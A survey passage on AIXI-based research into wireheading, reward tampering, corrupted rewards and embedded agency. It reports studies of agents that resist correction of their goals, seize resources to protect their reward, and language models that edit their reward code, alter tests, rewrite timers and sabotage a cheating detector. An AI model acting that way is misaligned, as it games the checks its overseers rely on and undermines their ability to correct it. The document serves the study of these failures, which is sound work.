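Bill Hibbard proposed an agent that maximizes a function of the world's state, as represented in the agent's own model. Such an agent gains nothing from a faked signal. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he granted that the approach requires an accurate model, but argued that agents with bad models would fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

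A utility function is harder to specify than a reward signal. Nobody knows how to define "make humans happy" in terms of the internal states of a neural network. Tom Everitt, a doctoral student of Hutter's at the Australian National University, looked for a way to keep the convenience of reward. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximize that function.

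Their chess example shows that this is not enough by itself, because the agent can manipulate the evidence to point to a goal that is easier to reach. The agent gives a probability of 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at +1, it will conclude that the second hypothesis is true, so it values this plan at 1 and prefers it to honest play.

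Everitt and Hutter therefore restricted the agent's actions. The agent makes two predictions for each state, one of the reward its sensor will show, and one of the reward that the unknown utility function would give. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action could lead to. With the sensor fixed at +1, the first prediction is +1 for certain, while the second gives +1 a probability of only 1/3, so the agent may not do it. Under the restriction, the value of an action $a$ becomes

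$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

where $B$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$ and $C$ is the agent's current belief in the utility function $u$. The observed reward has dropped out. Losing is now worth $-\tfrac23+\tfrac13=-\tfrac13$, and the agent plays for the neutral position. It can still learn from rewards once they arrive, but it cannot expect to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction.

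They tested this in a toy world of 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor conditions: honest, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at +3. The ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. The restricted agent recovered its beliefs about ten candidate utility functions from two states known to be honest, and under most settings the restriction left it only honest states to choose from. The result assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is honest, and how to guarantee this in general was still open. The theory also covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

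### Three ways of valuing the future

An agent might also leave its sensors alone and change its own goal. In Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 in all circumstances. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future:

| Agent | Judges future events by | Expects its future actions to follow | Result |
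|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy or the modified one | Wants to modify itself |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The modified policy | Makes only harmless changes |

The hedonistic agent types the command to change its goal, because every future will then look perfect. The ignorant agent is indifferent, because it does not realize that a changed goal would change its moves. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone, because it foresees that its future self would otherwise stop trying to win, which is bad by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem for each type. For the realistic agent, they assumed that the agent's beliefs and utility function do not depend on the modifications themselves,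 and that it knows what each modification would do.

The theorem does not cover percepts, so a realistic agent might still rewrite the chess program to report wins. Value reinforcement learning was meant to address this problem. A realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrong goal. And it may remove its own exploration, because Thompson sampling and similar methods usually lower expected utility. Leike and his colleagues had proposed such exploration as a remedy for AIXI's bad priors.

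### When the agent cannot trust its reward

Wireheading is only one way observed reward can differ from what the designers meant. In a boat racing game, an agent trained by OpenAI researchers circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and got a high score while losing every race. Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg (2017) treated such cases together in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, each state has a true reward, which a corruption function turns into the reward the agent observes.

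"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (2017) first proves a no-free-lunch theorem. If rewards can be corrupted in any way, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. Because the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, it must act the same way in both. A policy that earns a true reward of 90 over 100 steps in one world therefore earns 10 in the other. For example, suppose water short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, so that the robot observes full reward in the shower. The robot cannot know whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

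Limiting the corruption does not help much. Everitt and colleagues constructed a class of easy environments with no traps and at most two corrupt states. With 100 states at risk, an ordinary reward maximizer can still lose 0.99 per step compared with the best policy. An agent that tries to maximize the true reward, using the observed reward only as evidence, can lose just as much because it cannot tell from its observations which states are corrupt.

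Letting the agent learn about a state from elsewhere does help. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it sees the shower's reward only while it is in the shower. With what the paper calls decoupled feedback, such as stories or a supervisor's evaluation of other situations, it can compare reports from several states. If at most $q$ states distort its senses, a majority vote among reports from more than $2q$ states gives the right answer, so three reports are enough when one state is corrupt. This assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is. A human teacher with a systematic bias could mislead the agent in every state, and the majority vote would then be wrong too.

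### Tracing incentives in a diagram

Everitt completed his thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2018 and continued the work at DeepMind. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), first released in 2019 and later revised, brought most of the earlier proposals into one framework. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect the agent's decisions, the events they affect and the rewards. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions through that thing to a reward, and even then it may not have one.

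An ordinary reward maximizer's actions can change its future reward function and, through it, its future reward, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with the function. Scoring all futures with its present function removes that incentive. But the future function still determines the agent's future actions, and these affect the world that the present function scores. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to protect its function from any change. Designers can remove this incentive too by making the agent plan as if it would go on following its present function, even though it might not.

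A small grid world illustrates the difference. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

- The ordinary maximizer makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both.
- The agent that protects its present function avoids the user and collects rocks.
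- The agent that ignores future changes to its function neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.
- An agent that treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended function goes to the user as soon as possible.

The second agent reasons like the one in the ten-step example that had no motive to tamper, so it has no such motive either, but it defends a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one. The third accepts correction but does nothing to protect its function from accidents.

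Everitt and colleagues listed the assumptions behind these results. The reward function must not affect the world directly, for example by convincing others that the agent will cooperate, and it must score states of the world rather than future versions of itself. For some of the agents, it must also carry no information about how the world works. For the separate problem of tampering with the function's *input*, as with a delusion box, they adapted Hibbard's idea of basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, which works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. Under these assumptions the remedies can be combined, but they don't show how to specify a good reward function.

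### The argument of 2022

By this time Hutter had moved away from "likely no". *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which he wrote with Michael Cohen and Badri Vellambi, states that AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking". Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the claim beyond AIXI in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022).

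"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" (2022) describes a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that the reward is the number on the box or that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the second hypothesis is right, the agent receives full reward. The argument has six premises, and each is open to some objection.

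1. The agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as a human does, so it will think of both. A system trained on a narrow task might not, though it would then hardly count as advanced.
2. It understands the value of experiments and acts on that understanding. AIXI's planning includes this, but under a dogmatic prior AIXI may never try anything new.
3. It has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended. Much of Everitt's work can be read as a search for such a bias.
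4. The experiment costs little on either hypothesis. Operators who watch the agent and shut it down for trying would raise the cost, as in the ten-step example.
5. Intervening is possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions. This is doubtful for a program that can only output chess moves, and more plausible for one that can talk to people or use the internet.
6. An advanced agent would probably defeat people who tried to stop it. That depends on how large its advantage is, and on whether the people have capable AI of their own.

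Cohen and his coauthors add that the agent would not stop at the piece of paper, because it could always make its future reward a little more secure by using more resources to protect the camera. This would put it in competition with humans for energy. They also discuss designs that avoid at least one of the argument's premises, such as agents that imitate people or plan only a short way ahead.

The most far-reaching objection is to the premise that the agent tries to maximize reward at all. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner pointed out that in most practical training, reward is a signal that adjusts a network's parameters. It strengthens whatever computations came before it, and these need not include any wish for reward. AIXI's equation does maximize reward explicitly, so the results about AIXI still hold, but they do not automatically carry over to trained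 networks. Such networks could still tamper with their reward. If one happens to do so during training and nobody notices, the resulting reward will strengthen the habit.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

Jan Leike had moved from Hutter's group to DeepMind, where he, Everitt, Orseau, Legg and others built a set of small test environments, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, a small version of the delusion box, the agent gets reward for tomatoes that appear watered and can step onto a square that makes them all appear watered. Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, collected high reward there while neglecting the plants. Neither algorithm plans as AIXI does, so this kind of failure does not require explicit planning. Leike went to OpenAI in 2021 and led its Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products,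 and joined Anthropic. Everitt stayed at DeepMind and kept studying agents' incentives with causal models.

Language models later provided more direct evidence. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model had not been trained to edit this code and rarely did so, in 45 of 32,768 trials. In 7 of these, it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model without the earlier training never edited the code in 100,000 trials.

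In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported much higher rates of cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, without having done any such training itself. OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or about 30%, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR attributed the gap at least partly to the model being able to see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. When the task was to make a program faster, o3 in some cases rewrote the timer that measured the program's speed. Asked afterwards whether this kind of behavior matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. So it was not simply confused about the task, though the result does not show whether it was pursuing the score itself or repeating habits that training had rewarded.

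In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied how learning to cheat affects a model's other behavior. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, and in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage the tool. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable did not stop it from cheating, but largely prevented other kinds of misbehavior from developing.

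## Can AIXI describe an agent inside its world? Objections, repairs and the 2024 textbook

In Hutter's setting, the world can affect the agent only by sending it percepts. But a robot running an approximation of AIXI would be a physical object, which the world could also overheat, rewire or break. In the mid-2010s, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argued that this mismatch makes AIXI the wrong ideal to build toward.

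Their objection makes two claims that are easier to judge separately. The first is that AIXI treats its own computation as safe from the world, so it may not recognize that an anvil could destroy it. The second is that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world with an AIXI in it.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compared AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and never has to think about their own brain. They call such agents dualistic. An embedded agent has no fixed channels to the world, is smaller than the world, is made of the same kind of parts, and can reason about itself and change itself. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* makes clear that the complaint is about the kind of agent AIXI describes, not the fact that nobody can run it. These critics would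 have accepted an answer that needed unlimited computing power if it had described an embedded agent.

### The anvil

Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) presents the claim about damage as a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI. The defender proposes a sensor that scans the agent's own transistors, so that the agent can learn how its hardware works. Bensinger replies that the agent would learn to predict the sensor's readings, but under its equation every future action would still come from the full calculation on intact memories, so it could not foresee that damage would change how it chooses.

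The defender then suggests that people could train the agent to stay away from cliffs by punishing it a little whenever it nears one. Bensinger objects that this teaches the agent to predict the punishment button. The agent has no reason to avoid a danger its programmers overlook, and once they leave the room it has a reason to test whether nearing the cliff still brings punishment.

The last suggestion is to add programs that halt, so that the agent can at least represent the end of its experience. Bensinger thinks these programs would get too little weight, because for each one there is a simpler program that fits the same past and keeps running. Similarly, a person who has repeatedly burned himself on a toaster does not conclude that the universe will end if he touches it again.

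In the comments, a reader pointed out that small children make this kind of mistake and survive because their parents watch them. Bensinger agreed that a better architecture might not be enough without good data. He conceded that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a concept of death but eventually developed one.

The usual definition of AIXI already includes programs that halt. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines their effect. If, after some action, programs with a tenth of the total weight print nothing more, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to only 0.9. Martin and his coauthors interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes reward, this is equivalent to a 10% chance of entering a state where the reward is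 0 forever.

An agent can therefore plan around death without any explicit concept of it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. The safe action pays 1 per step. The risky one pays 2 but ends the interaction with probability 1/2 each time, before the reward arrives. If the reward in step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$, always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth

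$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}=\tfrac23,$$

so the agent plays safe.

Subtracting the same number from every reward normally changes no preferences. Here, subtracting 3 makes the safe policy worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent takes the risk. Death is still worth 0, which is now better than anything the agent can get by staying alive. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are positive and seeks it when they are negative. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, but they admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

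AIXI also has to learn how dangerous its world is, and it learns only while it survives. Compare two hypotheses that differ only in that one includes a 10% risk of death per step. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds in favor of the safe hypothesis by 1/0.9, so the odds rise about eightfold after 20 steps. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk along the path it actually takes goes to zero, however dangerous that path is. The estimate can stay high for actions it never tries, so an agent that always keeps back from a cliff edge may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

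Bensinger was therefore wrong that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction, but right to doubt that it would learn the danger from experience. Whether AIXI avoids the anvil depends on how much initial weight it gives to programs that stop when it is destroyed, and the dogmatic prior shows how little the theory constrains such weights.

It is also unclear whether the missing probability has much to do with death. Programs can stop printing for many reasons, such as an endless calculation. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying, and they propose treating it as ignorance. The agent then considers every way of distributing it among possible futures and values each policy by its worst case. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the usual values.

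In the two-action example the lowest reward is 1, so the worst case after the percepts stop is a reward of 1 per step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it to playing safe. Subtracting 3 from every reward no longer changes the choice, because the worst-case reward also falls by 3. The agent no longer has an odd attraction to death or any special fear of it. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

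### A world too large for its own hypotheses

The claim about size rests on how uncomputable AIXI is, which Leike measured in his thesis. Hutter had thought that AIXI's choice of action was *limit computable*, meaning that a program could keep revising its answer until it settled on the right one. Leike proved that in general it is not. When two actions are equally good, a program that keeps improving its estimates may switch between them forever. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem and is limit computable. Exact AIXI is harder to compute than every environment in its mixture, so it cannot be part of any of them.

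Limiting AIXI's computation does not solve the problem. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) considers a predictor like AIXItl that examines only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Checking them all takes more than $t$ steps, so any program that simulates a world containing the predictor also needs more than $t$ steps per turn. The predictor excludes such programs and therefore gives zero probability to any world that contains it.

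Soares also described a game that Hutter's framework cannot express. A box lets each agent take one prize, but an agent that solves a very demanding calculation can crack it open and take all ten. A thermometer destroys the prizes if computing makes the agent too hot. Two agents could take the same action and get different results because one computed more efficiently. In Hutter's framework the environment receives only the actions, so it cannot respond to this difference, and Legg–Hutter intelligence cannot be used to determine which agent would do better.

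Letting an agent reason about itself as part of the world causes a different kind of problem. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. The agent searches for proofs about how much each choice would pay. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. With enough time to search, it always takes the $5.

If the agent found a proof that taking the $10 would bring nothing, it would take the $5. The statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. Löb's theorem (1955) says that if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore finds a proof of the statement and takes the $5. AIXI avoids this problem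 because its equation treats its actions as free inputs and never predicts them, but this also keeps AIXI outside its world.

### Reasoning about equals

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made the most radical repair in 2012. In the extreme version of their space-time embedded intelligence, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and the universe can overwrite those bits like any others. This deals with the anvil and the heat. But Wyeth and Hutter, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doubt that the model is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Soares complained that the model has to be given a set of beliefs about the universe, when the hard part is to say what those beliefs should be.

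Other repairs keep the agent separate and enlarge its set of hypotheses. They use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that indicates whether a program with random elements prints 1 with a probability above a given number $p$. The programs can also query the oracle, even about themselves, which seems to create a paradox. For example, a program could query whether it is more likely to print 1 or 0, and then print whichever the oracle indicates is less likely.

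Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) explain how to avoid the contradiction in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. The oracle must answer correctly when the probability is above or below $p$, but it may answer at random when the two are equal. If it flips a fair coin for the contrary program, that program prints 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong. For programs that may never finish, the oracle can assign the missing probability to either answer, which removes the gaps that Martin and colleagues interpreted as death.

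Such an oracle is limit computable, and Leike and colleagues construct one in stages. At stage $k$, the procedure lists the first $k$ questions, rounds the oracle's answers to multiples of $2^{-k}$, and runs each program for $k$ steps to check whether the answers contradict its behavior. It refines the answers that pass and backtracks from those that fail. The resulting oracle cannot reveal which programs halt, because the random answers hide that information.

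With the oracle, an agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. This solves the *grain of truth* problem in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players of a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy, if each gives some initial probability to the strategies the others actually use. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

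Leike and colleagues use the repeated prisoner's dilemma as an example. In each round, both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. One class of strategies contains all those that cooperate until a given round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. The class that Leike and colleagues build with the oracle contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to mixtures of its own strategies.

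If the players also have to learn the rules of their world, however, those that only maximize expected reward may, like AIXI, explore too little to play well. Players that use Thompson sampling do converge to an approximate equilibrium.

A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle therefore answers the claim about size, and it is easier to approximate than AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. However, it still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know how it would treat improvements to its own program. It also does not help with Soares's thermometer, because the world still responds only to the agent's actions.

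### Predicting its own actions

In 2023 Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI. AIXI plans as if it will choose the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, so it predicts what it will do later and chooses the next action with the highest value given that prediction. For this to work, an optimal policy has to be among those the agent considers possible for itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) used reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Self-AIXI still assumes that agent and environment are independent, so it learns nothing about one from evidence about the other.

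Wyeth and Hutter's paper on embeddedness drops this assumption most directly. Their *joint AIXI* applies Solomonoff's universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if a single program had produced both. When the agent predicts percepts, it then gives more weight to programs that predicted its past actions well, so an action can be evidence about the world as well as a cause of changes in it. The prior gives every finite sequence of actions some probability, so the agent can always calculate what it should expect after an action it is unlikely to take. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail.

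In the test case, which is about as simple as possible, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Joint AIXI's choices come from a process that is harder to compute than the programs in its mixture, so the mixture is not guaranteed to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown in 2011 that Solomonoff's method can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence copies the one before it, if the other bits are chosen badly enough. It follows that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never learns to predict the echo reliably, and the probability it gives to the right reward falls short of 1 by some fixed margin again and again. If that probability were 0.9 on 50 occasions, the combined probability of getting all 50 right would be only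 about 0.5%, and over time the combined probability goes to zero. AIXI's mixture, by contrast, contains the echo program as a hypothesis, so the probability it gives to the whole history of echoes never falls below that program's initial weight.

The missing probability matters here too. Suppose the predictor gives 0.6 to the echoed reward and 0 to the other one, and the missing 0.4 belongs to programs that have stopped. Normalization divides each probability by the total, 0.6, which raises the echoed reward's probability to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after normalization the predictor learns every deterministic computable environment in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

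The failure does not show that joint AIXI would behave badly, because it chooses its own actions and may never produce the uncomputable sequence that defeats its predictor. The success covers only worlds without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter think it probably does not extend to random ones, but the question is open. The result also sets no limit on how long learning takes, and accurate predictions along one path do not ensure good choices between paths. The anvil remains a problem. Joint AIXI's programs can describe a blow that changes the agent's later actions, but its planning still assumes that it will be there to choose the best action each time.

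*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, November 2025) extended joint prediction to games with several agents. Most of the team works at Google, and it included Hutter, who was by then at both Google DeepMind and the Australian National University. Their agents form beliefs about "universes", each of which includes the agent's own behavior along with everything else. A universe with two similar agents can be described by a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent that prefers short programs expects others to resemble it.

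This changes how the agent acts in a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If the agent expects its copy to make the same choice with probability $q$, cooperating has an expected reward of $3q$ and defecting has an expected reward of $q+5(1-q)$. The agent cooperates when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

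Classical game theory recommends defection, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. They prove that if each agent's hypotheses include the real universe, their agents converge to approximate equilibria in which each responds as well as possible according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about what would have followed from another choice. The agents approach equilibria based on their true similarity only under further conditions.

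As an alternative to reflective oracles, Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor that can consider universes containing agents that use the same predictor, so that the real universe is among the hypotheses. They also see a link to current AI systems, since models trained on sequences of actions and observations already predict both together.

### The 2024 textbook

Catt also wrote a textbook of about 500 pages with Hutter and David Quarel, published in May 2024. On his page for the book, Hutter describes *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) as both a prequel and a sequel to his earlier one. It first teaches late undergraduates the probability, information theory and computability they need, and it covers two decades of further work, including the grain of truth problem. It also includes practical material that the theory lacked in 2005,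 with context tree weighting for learning, Monte Carlo tree search for planning, pseudocode for readers to implement and experimental results to compare against.

The book ends with a philosophical discussion of whether people can build superintelligent agents, whether they inevitably will, and what might follow. Legg, who had ended his own thesis with a warning about such machines, recommended the book, saying it takes the reader from probability theory to the safety of superintelligence.

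The book also laid the groundwork for some of the later work on death. One section suggests including sequences that end among the possible outcomes, an idea Wyeth and Hutter developed in their paper on ignorance. But the book's description still calls AIXI an optimal agent that "learns to act optimally in unknown environments", although Orseau had shown in 2010 that this is not true in general.
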